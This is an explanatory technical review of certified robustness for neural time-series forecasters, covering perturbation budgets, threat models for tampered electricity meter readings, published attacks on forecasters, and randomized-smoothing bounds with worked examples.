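# Certified robustness and formal uncertainty bounds for neural time-series forecasters

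## Forecasters, perturbed inputs and what a guarantee says

In certified robustness, a branch of machine learning, researchers mathematically prove that small changes to a model's input cannot move its output beyond a stated limit. In time-series forecasting, the input is a series of past measurements, such as electricity use or the positions of a vehicle, and the output is a prediction of the values that follow. Related research develops intervals around forecasts, with guarantees on how often they contain the true outcome. Neural networks now produce many of the most accurate forecasts, but accuracy on past data does not limit how wrong the next forecast can be, especially if someone has tampered with the measurements.

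The subject grew out of image recognition, where Szegedy and colleagues found in 2013 that accurate classifiers can fail after changes a person can hardly see. In *Robust Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting* (2022), Yoon, Park and colleagues proposed a formal definition of robustness for forecasters that output probabilities, and knew of no earlier one. Attacks have since become easier to mount. In *INTARG* (2026), Tokgoz, Gungor and colleagues raised prediction error by a factor of up to 2.42 while attacking fewer than 10% of time steps. In electricity markets, the harm is financial. *Detect, Repair and Audit* (2026) points out that corrupted meter readings can bias the forecasts behind a virtual power plant (a group of small generators and batteries that trades as one), which leads the operator to make wrong market decisions.

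### The forecasting task

Electricity load is the power that consumers in an area draw. A forecaster of hourly load, for example, reads the most recent hourly values, called the window, and predicts a number of future hours, called the horizon. *How Seasonal Reference Choice Changes the Apparent Gains of Chronos Models* (ChandraMohan, 2026) compares two pretrained neural forecasters with simple rules such as weekly persistence, which copies the value from the same hour a week earlier. It uses windows of up to 2,048 hours, about twelve weeks, and horizons of 24 and 168 hours.

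A point forecast gives one number for each future hour. A probabilistic forecast gives a distribution for each hour, often as quantiles. If the 0.9 quantile for 6 p.m. is 60 megawatts (MW), the model assigns a 90% probability to a load below 60 MW. Chronos-2 (Ansari, Shchur and colleagues, 2026), one of the two networks in that comparison, reads up to 8,192 past steps and outputs quantiles for up to 1,024 future ones, including the extreme quantiles 0.01 and 0.99. ChandraMohan used the 0.5 quantile, the median, as the point forecast.

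### Perturbations and budgets

A perturbation δ is a list of changes, one per reading, that an attacker adds to the window x, so the forecaster receives x + δ. The budget r caps the size of δ, which can be measured in different ways. The ℓ∞ norm of δ is its largest entry, ignoring signs. The ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5 MW, an attacker may shift every reading in the window by 0.5 MW at once, but with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 MW, an attacker who shifts one reading by 0.5 MW cannot change any others.

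The norm and the budget are part of the threat model, which states what the attacker may do. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?*, also specify the attacker's goal (any large error, or one particular false forecast) and the attacker's knowledge. A white-box attacker has the model's internal parameters, while a black-box attacker can only submit windows and observe the forecasts. The attacker's knowledge doesn't affect a certificate, because a proof about every perturbation within the budget holds however the attacker found it.

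### Four claims that sound alike

Let f(x) be the forecast for 6 p.m. tomorrow and y the load that then occurs. People who call a forecaster "robust" may mean any of the following:

- Stability: |f(x + δ) − f(x)| ≤ ε for every δ within the budget. The forecast moves by at most the tolerance ε.
- Accuracy under attack: |f(x + δ) − y| stays small for every δ within the budget.
- Coverage: an interval around the forecast contains y in a stated share of cases, say 90%.
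- Empirical robustness: a particular attack, run with a particular amount of computing, did little damage.

A certificate in the usual sense proves stability. To get from there to accuracy under attack takes one line, the triangle inequality:

|f(x + δ) − y| ≤ |f(x) − y| + ε.

If the forecast from the true readings misses by 3 MW and no permitted perturbation moves it by more than 2 MW, the attacked forecast misses by at most 5 MW. Yoon and colleagues likewise say that a forecaster that is insensitive to perturbations and accurate on clean data keeps its quality under attack. The true value y is not known when the forecast is issued, so the clean error can at best be estimated from past performance. The proof covers only ε, the limit on how far a perturbation can move the forecast.

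A forecaster can be perfectly stable and still inaccurate. Suppose a model predicts 50 MW for every hour, whatever its input window contains. No perturbation changes the forecast, but it is wrong by 15 MW whenever the load is 65 MW. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give a similar example for classification, in which a model outputs the same class for every input, so every input is certified but accuracy is low.

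Weekly persistence is a less artificial case. Its forecast copies the reading from a week earlier, so a perturbation budget of r can shift it by up to r. In ChandraMohan's comparison, its mean absolute error for one zone of the Moroccan city of Tetouan in the last quarter of 2017 was 921.0, against 523.3 for Chronos-2. On a Portuguese meter where 99.4% of hourly values equalled the value a week earlier, it could have an error at or near zero. How much accuracy a very stable forecaster gives up depends on the data, so anyone who reports a certified radius needs to include the clean error.

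Coverage is about how often an interval contains the true value y, and it need not involve an attacker. The 0.05 and 0.95 quantiles of a probabilistic forecast should contain the load 90% of the time, but a network can learn quantiles that are too close together. *Foundation models for time series forecasting* (2025) reports tests on load data from ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, with a 90% target. Intervals based on the forecaster Chronos-Bolt contained the true value 91.3% of the time in one setting, and coverage degraded in the settings with a full year of data. These are measured rates, and a guarantee also requires an argument for why the rate will persist. Conformal prediction, which sets the width of the intervals from past errors, is based on such an argument and holds under certain assumptions.

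Empirical robustness is the weakest of these claims because it depends on which attack the tester chose. Zhang and colleagues attacked pretrained forecasters in two main ways: projected gradient descent, which follows the model's own gradients towards a larger error, and a black-box search, which only queries the model. The gradient attack raised the error of one forecaster, TimeMoE, by 19% on electricity data and 4% on weather data, while the black-box search raised it by 37% and 41%. The black-box search did more damage on all eight datasets, so testing with the gradient attack alone would have made TimeMoE look much more robust than it is. The researchers think the gradient attack, supposedly the stronger of the two, probably did less damage because TimeMoE's internal switching between sub-networks disrupts the gradients.

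### A tolerance in place of a label

Most of the theory of certificates comes from classification, where the property to protect is obvious. A classifier outputs a label, and a certificate proves that the label stays the same for every input within distance r of the original. The largest radius that can be certified is the distance to the nearest input with a different label.

A load forecast is a number rather than a class label, so almost any change to an input reading moves it by some fraction of a megawatt, and most of these movements are harmless. The user therefore has to choose a limit ε on how far the forecast may move, and should base it on the decision that depends on the forecast. For example, an operator with 2 MW of spare capacity can tolerate a 2 MW movement. The certified radius is then the largest perturbation budget for which the forecast provably moves by at most ε.

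Zhang and Frank (2026), in *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression*, set the tolerance at 10 degrees for a model that estimates the rotation of handwritten digits and at six years for one that estimates age from a photograph. On a simple quadratic test function, their mean certified radius was 0.114 with a tolerance of 0.2 and 0.250 with a tolerance of 0.5, so a radius can't be interpreted without its tolerance. Their certificate measures movement from the model's own prediction rather than from the true value, so it can be computed before the outcome is known.

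### The exact case: a linear forecaster

For one class of models the worst case has a formula. Let the forecast for the next hour be a weighted sum of the last three readings, most recent first, with weights w = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). If the readings are 52, 50 and 47 MW, the forecast is 31.2 + 15 + 4.7 = 50.9 MW. A perturbation changes it by

f(x + δ) − f(x) = 0.6δ₁ + 0.3δ₂ + 0.1δ₃.

The window has cancelled out, so the attacker's options are the same at every window. Set r = 0.5. Under the ℓ∞ norm the attacker does best by shifting all three readings by 0.5 in the same direction, and the forecast moves by 0.5 × (0.6 + 0.3 + 0.1) = 0.5 MW. Under the ℓ2 norm that attack is too expensive, since its length is √(3 × 0.25), or about 0.87. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the movement to r times the ℓ2 norm of the weights:

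0.5 × √(0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01) ≈ 0.34 MW.

The attacker reaches this limit by spending the budget in proportion to the weights, with changes of about 0.44, 0.22 and 0.07.

*Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues, 2023) uses the general rule that a linear model's worst error under attack equals |y − f(x)| + r‖w‖\*. Here ‖w‖\* is the dual norm of the weights, the most that a perturbation of size 1 can move the output. It is the sum of the absolute weights for an ℓ∞ budget and the ℓ2 norm for an ℓ2 budget. If the load in the example turns out to be 51.5 MW, the clean error is 0.6 MW and the worst error under the ℓ∞ budget is exactly 1.1 MW. The bound from the triangle inequality is therefore exact for linear models.

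The formula can also be solved for the certified radius. For a tolerance of 1 MW, the radius is 1/‖w‖\*, which is 1.0 MW under ℓ∞ and about 1.47 MW under ℓ2. The norm ‖w‖\* is the forecaster's Lipschitz constant, the number L such that the output moves by at most L times the movement of the input.

### Why neural networks need bounds

Many neural networks use ReLU units, which compute a weighted sum of their inputs and replace negative results with zero. A network of such units is piecewise linear. Within a region of window space where the same units are active, it behaves like the three-weight example, but each region has its own effective weights. An exact answer requires working through every region that a perturbation within the budget can reach.

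A single hidden layer of 100 units that reads a 24-hour window can divide the space of windows into about 10²³ regions, and the number grows steeply with the length of the window and the depth of the network. A better algorithm is unlikely to make the exact approach practical. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) proves that for ReLU networks of two or more layers, it is NP-hard to compute the Lipschitz constant or even to approximate the maximum output within any constant factor. NP-hard problems have no known algorithm that stays fast as the problem grows. The paper also shows that, under a standard conjecture, brute-force enumeration of regions is close to the best possible method. These theorems concern the hardest networks of each size, so an exact answer may still be feasible for a small or specially built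 network. Chronos-2 is large, with 120 million parameters, and it is not piecewise linear because its attention layers multiply functions of the input by one another.

Researchers therefore compute an upper bound instead, U(r), that is at least as large as the true worst movement. Bound propagation obtains one by tracing ranges of inputs through the network, while randomized smoothing obtains one by averaging the forecasts from many noisy copies of the window. If U(r) ≤ ε, the certificate holds. Otherwise the result is inconclusive, because the forecaster may be fragile or the bound may be loose.

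An attack gives an upper bound on the true radius, since any perturbation that breaks the tolerance must be larger than that radius. Zhang and Frank ran both certification and an attack on 100 images of digits. In 18 cases the attack reached the limit of its search range. In the other 82, the radius it found was on average 3.41 times the certified one. Some of that gap comes from looseness in the certified bound and some from weakness in the attack, and the experiment cannot separate the two.

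### Which window the certificate concerns

Definitions of stability start from the true window x, which the defender of an attacked system does not have. The defender has the received window, x′ = x + δ, and has to compute the certificate there. This turns out to be enough. A certificate at x′ covers every window within r of x′. Distance works the same in both directions, so if the attacker moved the window by at most r, the true window x is among those covered, and

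|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ ε.

In the linear example, suppose an attacker lowers all three readings by 0.5 MW. The defender receives 51.5, 49.5 and 46.5 and forecasts 50.4. Under the ℓ∞ budget of 0.5, the defender can certify that the untampered forecast lies between 49.9 and 50.9. The untampered forecast was 50.9, the upper bound of that interval.

The conclusion assumes that the attacker stayed within r, which the certificate does not check. Cullen and colleagues stress that attacked inputs can also receive certificates, so a certificate is not evidence that the input is genuine. The budget must also be fixed. Zhang and colleagues scale theirs by the variance of the clean window, which suits an experiment, but a defender who computes the variance from the received window may get a different number. It is safest to set r to the largest change the attacker could plausibly make.

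Researchers usually compute published radii at clean test inputs, so each radius measures how hard it is to move the output for that particular input. For a nonlinear forecaster, the radius varies from window to window, and an attacker can steer towards windows where it is small. An average over clean windows therefore does not predict the radius a defender will obtain during an attack.

### Confidence, and averages over many windows

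Bound propagation gives deterministic guarantees, which hold as long as the arithmetic is right. Cullen and colleagues call such methods "exact", although the bounds are often loose. Randomized smoothing uses a finite number of random samples, so its certificates hold with high probability, for instance 99.9%. This probability is over the draw of the samples. An unlucky draw can produce a false certificate, but a valid certificate covers every perturbation within the budget. An operator who certifies a forecast every hour with a 0.1% chance of failure each time should allow for up to about nine false certificates a year.

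False certificates have occurred in practice. For two of Zhang and Frank's 100 images, the attack violated the tolerance inside the certified radius, in one case at 0.39 times that radius. They attribute this to estimation error, and two failures in 100 is within what their 95% confidence level permits. They acknowledge that their confidence intervals rely on a large-sample approximation, so the stated probability is not strictly proven for a finite number of samples.

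Guarantees also differ in how many windows they apply to. A certificate is normally local, applying only to one received window. A Lipschitz constant is global and bounds how much the forecast can change between any two windows, so it usually gives a looser bound at a typical window. Coverage, in its basic form, is an average over windows. Intervals with 90% coverage over a year of hourly forecasts may miss 876 hours, and the definition allows those misses to include every hour of the 36 coldest days, when the grid operator needs the forecast most.

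## Which changes to the input a guarantee should cover

A certificate covers every perturbation in its threat model and none outside it. Suppose an operator has certified a load forecast against errors of up to 0.5 MW in every reading. If an attacker shifts one reading by 5 MW, the certificate no longer applies, even though all the other readings are correct. A useful threat model must match what someone with access to the measurements could do. A person who controls one meter, a person who intercepts the messages of many meters and a trader who can move a market price can each change the input in different ways.

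In *Adversarial Attacks on Probabilistic Autoregressive Forecasting Models*, Dang-Nhu, Singh and colleagues (2020) presented what they believed was the first attack on forecasters that output a sequence of probability distributions. The autoregressive models they attacked draw a value for the next step from a predicted distribution, feed it back in as if it were a measurement, and repeat. The forecast is an average over many such random paths, so the attacker has to estimate how that average responds to a change in the input window. They did this by separating the random part of each draw from the part that depends on the window. Small perturbations were then enough to attack models of stock prices and electricity consumption successfully. The attacker could target any statistic of the forecast, but a single norm limited the perturbation, as in image recognition. Much of the later work is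 about which limits are realistic for a time series.

### The same cap on every reading

The most common threat model sets the same limit on the change to each reading in the input window, which is called an ℓ∞ budget. It suits an attacker who controls a meter, or its connection to the forecaster, but must get false readings past a check for implausible values. Researchers usually standardise a series first, by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, so a limit of 0.1 lets each reading change by up to a tenth of a standard deviation.

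The cap limits the size of each error but not the pattern that the errors form. With a cap of 0.1, an attacker can raise 24 readings by 0.1 each or alternately raise and lower them by 0.1. To make the errors hard to notice, the attack in *Fre-CW* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) penalises changes to the window's frequency spectrum, which describes a series as a sum of regular cycles, such as the daily and weekly cycles in electricity demand. The attack aims to pull the forecast towards a false target, the true future raised by 10%. For the forecaster PatchTST on electricity data, it reduced the mean distance between the forecast and this target from 0.247 to 0.154. Without the frequency terms, it reduced the distance to 0.164, so most of the effect did not depend on them. An ℓ∞ certificate covers every pattern, smooth or jagged, in which each error stays under the cap.

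A guarantee that compares inputs time step by time step does not help much when a meter's clock is wrong. The meter reports correct values at the wrong times, which can mean a large error at every reading. Certificates for this case need a distance that allows for shifts in time.

### Total size, and how to convert between norms

Few real attackers face an ℓ2 budget, under which large changes to some readings leave less room for changes to others. Someone who controls a meter, for example, faces no such trade-off. The ℓ2 norm is common because randomized smoothing usually adds Gaussian noise to the input window, which yields ℓ2 certificates. Anyone who applies such a certificate to a compromised meter has to convert the attacker's actual limits into an ℓ2 budget.

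Suppose each of n readings may be off by up to c. The squared errors add up to at most nc², so

‖δ‖₂ ≤ c√n.

If each of 96 readings is off by 0.1 standard deviations, the total error has an ℓ2 size of 0.1 × √96 ≈ 0.98. The ℓ2 radius needed to cover errors of this size in every reading grows with the square root of the window length. It is 0.49 for 24 readings, 1.30 for the 168 hours in a week, and 9.05 for the 8,192 steps that Chronos-2 accepts as input. An ℓ2 certificate with a radius of 0.5 covers equal errors in all 96 readings only up to 0.5/√96, or about 0.05 standard deviations each. Someone who mistakes the radius for a limit on each reading's error overstates the protection nearly tenfold.

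It is easy to confuse a limit on the ℓ2 norm of the whole perturbation with a limit on each reading. Feng and colleagues limit the ℓ2 norm to ε when they state the problem, but their algorithm clips the attacked window, which normally limits each reading separately. They set ε to 0.25, which as a cap on each reading would allow an ℓ2 norm of up to 2.45 over 96 readings.

Converting a cap on each reading into an ℓ2 budget keeps the guarantee valid but can loosen the bound, depending on the forecaster. The set of perturbations with an ℓ2 size of at most 0.98 also includes a shift of 0.98 in a single reading, which the cap does not allow. Under a cap of c, the output of a linear forecaster with weights w changes by at most c‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. The ℓ2 budget gives a bound of c√n‖w‖₂ instead, where n is the number of readings. The two bounds are equal for a forecaster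 that averages the whole window, but for weekly persistence, which copies one of 168 readings, the converted bound is √168, or about 13, times too large.

The ℓ2 norm gives an exact worst case for linear forecasters that predict several hours at once. Such a forecaster multiplies the input window by a matrix H, which has one row of weights per future hour. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting* (Anand and Pappas, 2026) studies networks that carry a hidden state forward from step to step. For a linear version, it shows that when the input changes by at most r in the ℓ2 norm, the largest ℓ2 change in the whole forecast is r times the largest singular value of H, which is the most that H can stretch a vector of length 1.

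For example, the forecaster with weights 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 can predict a second hour by treating its first forecast as a reading. The weights for the second hour are then 0.66, 0.28 and 0.06, and the largest singular value of the two hours' weights is about 0.99. An ℓ2 budget of 0.5 MW can therefore move the two-hour forecast by at most 0.49 MW. Feeding the forecast back in is harmless here, but Anand and Pappas show that the worst case can grow exponentially with the horizon if the feedback amplifies errors.

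### Changes in proportion to each reading

Some tampering changes each reading in proportion to its size. A meter with a falsified calibration factor overstates every value by the same percentage, so the error is larger at the evening peak than at night. In *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting*, Su, Bao and Zhang (2026) let the attacker change each reading by up to 10% of its value. If the load ranges from 20 to 70 MW, the attacker can shift the lowest reading by 2 MW and the highest by 7 MW.

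A certificate that caps the change to every reading at 2 MW does not cover the attacks at the peak. A 7 MW cap covers them, but it also allows a 35% error in the lowest reading, so the bound may be much larger than anything the attacker can achieve. Converting to the ℓ2 norm has the same drawback, because the budget has to be 10% of the window's ℓ2 norm and the ℓ2 model lets the attacker apply all of it to one reading.

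The size of a relative budget also depends on where the scale has its zero. For example, 10% of 20 °C is 2 °C, but 10% of the same temperature in Fahrenheit, 68 °F, is 6.8 °F, or about 3.8 °C. After standardisation, a reading equal to the mean becomes zero, so a relative budget would not let the attacker change it at all. Relative budgets make sense for quantities with a natural zero, such as power, in their original units. Even then, they exclude an attacker who reports solar output at night, when the true value is zero.

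### Changes to a few time steps

An attacker who gained access to a meter ten hours ago can have altered only the last ten hourly readings. A guarantee that limits the number of altered readings must also limit the size of each change, because a single reading with an unlimited error can move a linear forecast as far as the attacker likes. Zhang and colleagues therefore limit both the share of steps that change and the change per step in their tests of six pretrained forecasters. By default, their attacker alters the end of the window, because they found that the steps nearest to the forecast tend to be the most vulnerable.

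These attacks could push a forecast toward a chosen result as well as make it less accurate. Zhang and colleagues altered a model's own forecast by flipping, scaling or tilting it, or by shifting part of it, then searched for an input perturbation that made the model output the altered version. The attacker does not need to know the true future to do this. Zhang and colleagues report that even very small perturbations could reverse a trend or add a drift. A certificate limits all such attacks equally, whatever result the attacker chooses.

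If an attacker can alter k readings by up to c each, the most they can move a linear forecaster's output is c times the sum of the k largest absolute weights. For example, if the weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and the attacker can alter one reading by up to 0.5 MW, the forecast can move by at most 0.3 MW. An ℓ∞ certificate with the same cap gives a valid bound of 0.5 MW, which overestimates the worst case because it allows all three readings to be wrong. An ℓ2 certificate needs a budget of c√k to cover the attack, here 0.5 MW, and its bound of 0.34 MW is also valid but slightly too high.

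Choosing a cap by matching the total size is unsafe. An error of 0.05 in each of 100 readings has an ℓ2 size of 0.5, the same as an error of 0.5 in one reading, but an ℓ∞ certificate with a cap of 0.05 covers only the first.

An attacker may also choose when to act. Tokgoz and colleagues attacked a forecaster that predicts household power use one step ahead from data recorded every minute, and started the attack when its prediction interval was unusually wide. Errors at the attacked steps were 2.42 times as large as under an attack that ignored the intervals and had a similar attack rate. Tokgoz and colleagues interpret a wide interval as a sign of confidence, but it normally indicates uncertainty, so some of the extra error may come from moments that were hard to predict anyway.

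The selective attack was also harder to detect. In one setting on the household data, the detector's F1 score fell from 0.369 to 0.165. The F1 score accounts for both missed attacks and false alarms, and its best value is 1.

### Attacks through other series

Many forecasters read several related series at once, such as the loads of neighbouring towns or the prices of a group of stocks. Liu, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Multivariate Time-Series Forecasting*, asked whether an attacker can distort the forecast of one series without changing its past values. For example, an investor might move the values of other stock indices to mislead the forecast for a target stock. In their threat model, the attacker cannot alter the target series, but can alter a limited number of the others, changing each value by no more than a set amount.

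One study tested DeepVAR, a probabilistic forecaster, on groups of ten series. It measured error with the quantile loss, which is low when the predicted quantiles fit the outcomes. On electricity data, the average loss was 0.285 without an attack. It rose by 20%, to 0.341, when the attacker altered one of the nine other series, and by 102%, to 0.577, when the attacker altered five. A second version of the attack, which chooses the series and the changes partly at random, roughly tripled the loss when it altered five series.

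The results on traffic data were weaker. The first version of the attack slightly reduced the loss, from 0.228 to 0.219 with one altered series and to 0.215 with three. With five, the loss rose to 0.277. Finding the most damaging set of series exactly is intractable, so Liu and colleagues used approximations. A better search might find a more harmful attack, so these results don't show that DeepVAR is safe against an attacker who controls only three traffic series.

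The choice of attack mattered on the electricity data too. A perturbation computed on a forecaster that reads only the altered series raised DeepVAR's loss from 0.288 to 0.322. The attack designed for DeepVAR raised it to 0.390, an increase about three times as large. A test that used attacks from single-series models would therefore have underestimated the risk.

A certificate that covers only the target series' history gives no guarantee against these attacks. The budget has to cover every series the forecaster takes as input, and its ℓ2 size depends on how many of them the attacker can alter. The table assumes ten series of 96 readings each and a cap of 0.1 standard deviations.

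| What the attacker can alter | Number of readings | ℓ2 budget needed |
|---|---|---|
| The last ten readings of one series | 10 | 0.32 |
| One whole series | 96 | 0.98 |
| Five whole series | 480 | 2.19 |
| All ten series | 960 | 3.10 |

The ℓ∞ budget is 0.1 in every row. An ordinary ℓ∞ certificate covers all four attackers, but it lets every reading vary, including those from meters the operator has secured. To account for the secured meters, the operator has to fix their readings in the calculation and let only the others vary.

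### One value per reading across overlapping windows

If a forecaster runs every hour on the previous 96 hours of data, each reading appears in 96 successive windows. A false reading that an attacker inserts into the record therefore has the same value in all 96. Su and colleagues point out that earlier attacks on forecasters compute a separate perturbation for each window, so the same 2 p.m. reading may be too high in one window and too low in the next.

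For example, suppose a forecaster continues the recent trend by taking 1.5 times the latest reading minus 0.5 times the one before. The forecast for 3 p.m. uses the readings from 2 p.m. and 1 p.m., and the forecast for 4 p.m. uses those from 3 p.m. and 2 p.m. An attacker who can change each reading by up to 0.5 MW wants to raise both forecasts as much as possible. The attacker would make the 2 p.m. reading too high for the first forecast, where its weight is 1.5, but too low for the second, where its weight is −0.5.

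If the attacker may choose a different value in each window, each forecast rises by 0.5 × (1.5 + 0.5) = 1 MW. If the attacker must use the same value for 2 p.m. in every window, the best choice is to make it too high. The first forecast still rises by 1 MW, but the second rises by only 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5 MW.

The difference was much larger in the experiments. Su and colleagues attacked the forecaster TimesNet on road traffic data, with full access to the model. Gradient attacks that treated every window separately raised its mean squared error by 60% to 105%. Their own attack, which gives each reading the same value in every window that contains it, raised the error by 15.5%. Averaged over four forecasters, this consistent attack raised the error by 9.5% on traffic data, 10.9% on electricity transformer data and 25.7% on electricity consumption data.

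Even the consistent attack has an unrealistic advantage. It computes the change to each reading from all the windows that contain that reading and from the true outcomes, including data that do not yet exist when the reading arrives. A real-time attacker would have to guess those future data.

Consistency does not make certificates for single windows too pessimistic, because an attacker who cares only about the 4 p.m. forecast can still raise it by the full 1 MW by lowering the 2 p.m. reading. The overestimate appears only when the worst cases of many forecasts are added up. In the example, the two separate bounds add up to 2 MW, but a consistent attacker can raise the forecasts by only 1.5 MW in total. An operator who wants to limit the cost of an attack over a whole day would need a certificate for all the windows together.

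### Attackers limited by an alarm

Anand and Pappas argue that the risk of detection, rather than an arbitrary norm, limits real attackers. In their threat model, the attacker may alter the readings in any way that does not make a detector raise more alarms than usual. One of their detectors is a small neural network that compresses and reconstructs the window and raises an alarm when the reconstruction is poor. The other raises an alarm when the ℓ2 distance between the forecasts and the incoming measurements is too large.

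On traffic data from San Francisco, a gradient attack increased the mean absolute error of their forecaster from 0.012 to 0.069 with either detector in place. An attack that used no information about the model raised it to 0.261 against the second detector. On data about births in the United States, the gradient attack barely changed the error, from 379.1 to 379.5, while the other attack raised it to 922.4. As with TimeMoE, testing with the gradient attack alone would have understated the forecaster's vulnerability. The other attack needs the alarm threshold and the true future values, so its results assume a very well-informed attacker.

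With such a threat model, the size of the perturbation depends on the detector. Anand and Pappas also attacked forecasters of one customer's electricity use, which they had retrained for robustness with each detector. The attacks had an ℓ2 size of 634 with the reconstruction detector and 236 with the forecast-error detector. Spread evenly over the 84-hour window, that is about 69 and 26 per hour, against a clean forecast error of about 46. The reconstruction detector allowed the larger attack even though it was set to give four or five false alarms a month, while the forecast-error detector was set to give two or three a year.

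A detector does not always give a budget for a certificate. Anand and Pappas describe a linear version of their model with an instability that lets an attacker drive the hidden state to very large values while the detector's measurement stays small, so no fixed r covers this attack. A simpler check can set a budget. If the operator rejects every reading that differs by more than 0.5 MW from that of an accurate second meter that the attacker cannot reach, the accepted readings are within 0.5 MW of the truth. The ℓ∞ budget is then 0.5 MW, and the ℓ2 budget for a 96-hour window is about 4.9 MW.

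## Bounding a forecast by averaging over random noise

Randomized smoothing bounds how far a forecast can move within a set perturbation budget. It works for almost any forecaster because the operator only has to run the model, without access to its parameters. The operator adds random Gaussian noise to the received window, runs the forecaster, repeats this thousands of times with fresh noise, and issues the median or mean of the results. If an attacker makes a small change to the window, all the noisy copies shift by the same amount. When that shift is small compared with the noise, the noisy copies look much the same with and without the attack, which limits how far their median or mean forecast can move.

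The guarantee applies only to this smoothed forecast. Smoothing does not make the original model, called the base model, any more robust. The budget r limits the ℓ2 norm of the change to the input, so an operator who starts with a cap on each reading must first convert it to an ℓ2 limit. A single number, such as the load at 6 p.m., is the simplest forecast to certify, because certifying a whole forecast distribution also requires a measure of how far the distribution has moved.

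### The Gaussian shift bound

Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise in each reading, and take any event that either happens or doesn't, such as "the forecast is below 52 MW". Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter based their 2019 certificate for image classifiers on a fact about such events. If the event has probability p under the noise, and an attacker then shifts the window by at most r, its new probability lies between

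Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ) and Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + r/σ).

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse function.

The lower limit comes from the event of probability p whose probability falls most when the window shifts. This event collects the noisy windows with the lowest ratio of likelihood after the shift to likelihood before it. For Gaussian noise, that ratio depends only on how far a noisy window lies in the direction of the shift, so the event contains everything on one side of a flat boundary at right angles to the shift. The boundary is at a distance of σΦ⁻¹(p) from the original window. The attacker moves the centre of the noise towards the boundary by r, which reduces the distance to σΦ⁻¹(p) − r and gives a lower limit of Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ). Moving the centre the other way gives the upper limit. Both limits hold for any forecaster.

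For a classifier, the smoothed output is the label that wins a vote among the noisy copies. The theorem of Cohen and colleagues, as *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers* (2021) restates it, says that the winner cannot change while

r < (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where p_A is a lower bound on the winner's share of the vote and p_B an upper bound on the runner-up's share. With σ = 0.25 and shares of 90% and 10%, the certified radius is 0.32.

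### The median of the noisy forecasts

A load forecast is a number, so smoothing can't use a majority vote over class labels. *Detection as Regression* (Chiang, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) addressed the same problem in object detection, where the coordinates of the box around an object are also numbers. It replaced the vote with the median of the noisy outputs.

The bound on the median follows from the shift bound. Suppose σ = 0.25 and r = 0.1, so that r/σ = 0.4, and let U be the 65.5th percentile of the noisy forecasts. A noisy forecast falls below U with probability 0.655, which is Φ(0.4). After a shift of 0.1, this probability is still at least Φ(0.4 − 0.4), or 50%, so the median cannot exceed U. By the same reasoning, the median cannot fall below the 34.5th percentile. In general, a shift of size r keeps the median between the percentiles Φ(−r/σ) and Φ(r/σ) of the noisy forecasts at the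 received window.

This bound is exact for the linear forecaster with weights 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The ℓ2 norm of the weights is 0.678, so noise of 0.25 MW in each reading gives the forecast a Gaussian distribution with a standard deviation of 0.25 × 0.678, or about 0.17 MW. Its 34.5th and 65.5th percentiles lie 0.4 standard deviations, or 0.068 MW, from the median. The true worst case for a budget of 0.1 MW is 0.1 × 0.678, which is also 0.068 MW.

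Larger budgets push the percentiles into the tails. To cover errors of 0.1 standard deviations in each of 96 readings, the operator needs r = 0.98. With σ = 0.25, the upper percentile is then about the 99.996th, which only one noisy forecast in 22,600 exceeds. If the operator uses the largest forecast in the sample as the upper bound, it takes about 68,000 runs to be 95% confident that this bound lies above that percentile.

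### Why the mean needs an extra assumption

Taking the mean of the noisy forecasts instead of their median gives no bound that holds for every forecaster. Suppose a model predicts 50 MW for almost all noisy windows and 1,050 MW for a rare group with a probability of 0.1%. The mean is 51 MW. With r/σ = 0.4, an attacker can raise the probability of the rare group to 0.36% and the mean to 53.6 MW. If the rare forecasts were ten times further from 50 MW, the mean would move ten times as far, while the median would remain 50 MW.

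A bound exists if the forecast always lies between known limits l and u. Writing g for the mean at the received window, Chiang and colleagues give the range after a shift as

l + (u − l) · Φ(Φ⁻¹((g − l)/(u − l)) ± r/σ).

Suppose the operator clips the linear forecaster's output to between 20 and 70 MW, and the mean is 50.9 MW. With r/σ = 0.4, the formula allows the mean to move between 43.0 and 57.9 MW. With limits of 0 and 100 MW, the range widens to between 35.3 and 66.4 MW. Nearly all the noisy forecasts in this example are within 0.5 MW of 50.9, but the formula uses only their mean and the limits, so the range must also cover a model that jumps between those limits.

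The mean does better than the median for models whose forecasts jump. Suppose a forecaster predicts 60 MW if the latest reading is above 50 MW and 40 MW otherwise, and the reading is 50.05 MW. An attacker who lowers the reading by 0.1 MW moves the base forecast from 60 to 40 MW. With σ = 0.25 MW, about 58% of the noisy forecasts are 60 MW before the attack and 42% after it, so the median also falls by 20 MW. The mean falls only from 51.6 to 48.4 MW, but the base model never predicts either of these loads. For vehicle paths, where a blend of two possible routes may lead into a wall, researchers have tried grouping the noisy outputs into clusters before combining them.

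### Acceptance regions and trimmed means

Rekavandi, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2024), in *RS-Reg*, start from an acceptance region, a range of outputs that the user considers good enough, such as 48 to 52 MW. The user also chooses a probability P. A model is robust at radius r if, for every perturbation up to r, its output falls inside the region with probability at least P. For a single noisy forecast, the shift bound gives the radius directly. If a share p_A of the noisy forecasts at the received window fall inside the region, the radius is

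σ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(P)).

With σ = 0.25, p_A = 0.99 and P = 0.8, the radius is 0.37. Choosing P = 0.8 means accepting that an attacker can push up to one in five noisy forecasts outside the region. A higher P shrinks the radius, which reaches zero when P equals p_A.

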